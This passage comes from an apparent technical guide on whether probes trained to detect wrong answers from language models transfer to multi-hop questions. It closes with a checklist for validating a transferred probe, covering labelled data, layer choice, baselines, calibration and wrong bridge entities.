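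The method has another weakness on multi-hop questions. After a model has written the wrong bridge entity, its probability for the final answer can be as high as after the right one. If the method falls back on that probability, it discards the probe where it might have helped. A correct recall about the wrong person may also look like the single-fact data the probe was trained on, and the method would then keep using a probe that wasn't trained on such errors. Nobody has tested either possibility.

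### What to check before relying on a transferred probe

The first step is to collect a few hundred of the model's own answers to the new questions and have a reliable judge grade them. In the factorised study, many features nearly reached their full performance with 128 to 256 labelled answers. With that many labels, training a new probe may be better than transferring an old one.

If transfer is still necessary, these checks address the failures described above:

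- Keep the setting the same. A probe trained on direct closed-book answers should not be assumed to work with passages or written reasoning.
- Choose the layer and token before looking at the new test results, and don't reverse a score that falls below 0.5.
- Compare the probe with the probability of the whole answer, the lowest token probability and a probe that reads only the question, all on the same answers.
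- Test the threshold as well as the ranking. Srey and colleagues found that features with a high AUROC were not always well calibrated, so a cut-off chosen on TriviaQA may flag far too many HotpotQA answers, or too few.
- Score wrong bridge entities separately from missing facts, because a good overall AUROC can hide a failure on wrong bridge entities.
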